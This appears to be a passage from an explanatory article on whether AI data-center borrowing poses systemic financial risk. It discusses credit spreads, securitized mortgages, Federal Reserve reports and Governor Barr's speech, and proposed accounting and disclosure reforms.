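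Furman finds it most reassuring that investors are nervous. In 2006, many people thought houses were too expensive, but few doubted the highly rated mortgage bonds that banks had created. Lenders already charge AI's weaker borrowers high interest rates. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default costs about 12 percent of the debt a year. Insuring Oracle's costs about 3 percent, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. If lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, those prices imply a yearly chance of default of no more than about 20 percent for CoreWeave and 5 percent for Oracle.

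This argument applies better to CoreWeave than to highly rated borrowers. According to 樊's summary, the extra interest on corporate bonds was still below its long-run median in the autumn, and had barely changed for investment-grade bonds. AI companies now issue almost a third of investment-grade bonds outside the financial sector. If everyone wrongly thinks some asset is safe, as Furman fears, it is more likely to be a highly rated bond like Beignet's than a neocloud's junk bond. But Beignet paid 2¼ percentage points more than the US government, which suggests that its buyers saw some risk.

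Losses could also spread without a maturity mismatch. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a working paper on the University of Chicago's business school website, argues that long-term contracts have started to work rather like credit. A contract with an AI firm raises a cloud company's value, which lets the company borrow more to build more data centers.

For example, lenders might let a cloud company borrow up to 40 percent of its value. When it is worth $100 billion, it borrows $40 billion. Then investors start to doubt that its main customer can pay, and its value falls to $70 billion. Lenders will now let it owe only $28 billion, so it has to find $12 billion as its loans fall due. It cancels orders for chips and buildings, which lowers the value of its suppliers, whose lenders then become more careful.

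A bust would hurt the economy even if it spared the banks. EPI estimated that if share prices fell from about 40 times company earnings to 30, households would lose around $10 trillion. People cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar of stock market wealth they lose, so spending would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP. The drop in data center construction would add to that decline. In Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, Van Nieuwerburgh says the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers".

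The evidence so far favors an outcome closer to 2001, with bondholders and private credit funds losing more than shareholders. This conclusion would weaken if companies began relying more on short-term loans, or if banks turned out to hold much more of the debt than they appear to.

### Warning signs in shares and mortgages

Van Nieuwerburgh finds that data center REITs have become riskier, with their beta rising from about 0.5 to about 1. Beta is the percentage by which their shares tend to move when the market moves 1 percent. He calculated it over three-year periods using monthly returns from 2018 through 2025, and adjusted for bond returns and other common influences on share prices.

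Van Nieuwerburgh then divided the S&P 500 into AI companies and everything else. Over the past three years, data center shares moved with the other companies as much as with the AI companies. He concludes that data center shares are a poor way for people to insure themselves against AI. A worker who fears losing a job to AI might buy these shares, hoping they will rise if AI does well. But if the shares mostly follow the whole economy, they could fall in an ordinary recession, when the worker is most likely to be unemployed.

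The result is suggestive but not strong. The first three-year period ends in December 2020 and includes the start of the pandemic, when demand for online services helped data centers while most of the market fell, which would make the early beta unusually low. The index has also come to depend mainly on Equinix and Digital Realty, which rent to thousands of customers, unlike the owner of a campus built for one AI tenant. And although a beta of 1 shows that the shares have become riskier for shareholders, it doesn't show that the landlords are likely to default.

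If Gete and Mercader are right that banks now make data center mortgages to sell them, some future losses will fall on bond investors rather than banks. But if investors suddenly stop buying, a bank is left with the loans it hasn't sold yet, as happened to many banks in 2007. Van Nieuwerburgh describes Gete and Mercader's finding as early evidence, and it doesn't show how many of the loans are bad.

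Turning the loans into bonds can also hide how risky they are, a point Van Nieuwerburgh draws from research on the 2008 crisis. Suppose a bond depends on ten data centers, each with a 5 percent chance of default in a given year, and its safest part loses money only if three or more default. The chance of that loss is about 1.2 percent if the defaults are unrelated, but 5 percent if all ten data centers rent to the same AI firm and default together. An investor who assumed the defaults were unrelated would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than four.

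### What central banks have concluded

The Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report* was the first since at least 2024 to have a section on data center debt, Lichtenberg reports. It described the banking system as sound and resilient, and found that banks' capital was close to a record high. But banks had large unrealized losses on older fixed-rate investments, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose. AI companies' heavy borrowing could help push those rates up.

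"Financing the AI Buildout" compares AI investment with the telecom boom and finds that it could soon be growing faster than telecom investment did. Hyperscalers needed less debt than the telecom companies because they had so much cash coming in, but that advantage has shrunk in 2026.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms to name the biggest risks to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. Twenty named AI, compared with ten out of 20 in the spring. The group is small, and some were worried about high share prices or cyberattacks that use AI rather than debt.

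Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, discussed the report in Milan on November 16 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). He said the largest AI companies had made commitments of up to $3 trillion or more that don't appear on their balance sheets, and that these were growing faster than their recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He was most concerned that nobody could tell who would take the losses. He said that uncertainty "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", since investors who don't know which funds are in trouble may pull out of all of them.

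The $3 trillion is a poor guide to how much lenders could lose. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was the companies' own future rent and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up only about 4 percent, or $120 billion. If AI revenue disappoints, a company that has ordered too many chips still has to pay for them, and its shareholders bear the loss. Lenders are at risk only if the company can't pay, which is unlikely for Microsoft or Alphabet but a more serious possibility for Oracle.

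The guarantees would not all come due. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus, for example, takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia has to pay only if the tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments.

Barr also wants banks to keep a large cushion against losses. In June, he warned that weaker capital rules and lighter supervision could give the economy a credit "sugar high" and encourage banks to take too much risk (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Barr*). Strong banks are the main reason to expect a bust to look more like 2001, so a lending boom is a bad time to weaken them.

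The Bank for International Settlements in January and Van Nieuwerburgh in March were less alarmed, but both wrote before CoreWeave's bonds fell. Van Nieuwerburgh thought it more useful to ask what could make the risk systemic than whether it already was systemic.

### Making the debt easier to see

Van Nieuwerburgh wants investors and regulators to be able to see who owes what, so that lenders charge the right price and dangerous concentrations show up early. He suggests changes that three groups of officials could make.

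The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, could change when a company must record a promise or include a separate vehicle's debt in its own accounts. Under the current rules, Meta can leave out both its future rent and its guarantee at Hyperion because it treats them as separate possibilities. In the earlier example, Meta would pay $12.3 billion to stay four more years or $10 billion to leave. If Meta had to assess the two promises together, it would have to record at least $10 billion, because it would owe at least that much either way.

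The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could require public companies to explain such promises more fully than they now do in the notes to their accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh would have them disclose when a tenant can leave and the terms of any guarantee.

The Federal Reserve, the Treasury and other regulators could compile a record of every large project's owner, lenders, tenant and guarantors, showing who would lose money if demand fell short. They could then see, for example, that five apparently separate bonds in an insurer's portfolio all depended on OpenAI.

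Investors can trace private credit's loans to software companies more easily than data center debt. The software loans had passed $500 billion by the end of 2025, and many of the funds that made them publish lists of what they hold, so nervous investors can see which funds are most exposed. Fears that AI-related debt could crowd out other borrowers have put pressure on business development companies with many software loans, according to Chicago Booth's article. Much of the data center debt is in project loans and separate vehicles that publish less.

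The proposals have weaknesses, though. Meta already reports the most it could lose on Hyperion, so investors who read the notes would learn little from longer ones. Bigger disclosures can also mislead, as the $3 trillion total shows. Moving every possible payment onto the balance sheet would make a company appear to owe money it will probably never have to pay. New rules for public companies also wouldn't apply to private funds and developers, which hold much of the risk.

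The map would avoid that last problem, but it would be the hardest to build because loans change hands, funds borrow from one another, and regulators in different countries would have to share confidential information. A list of legal owners would also be of limited use without the terms of each guarantee, which determine who pays.

The Federal Reserve already tests each year whether the largest banks could survive a severe recession, and the test includes their AI loans. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, said on November 16 that its staff had also begun to model how different AI outcomes, from a growth boom to a disappointment, would affect the economy.
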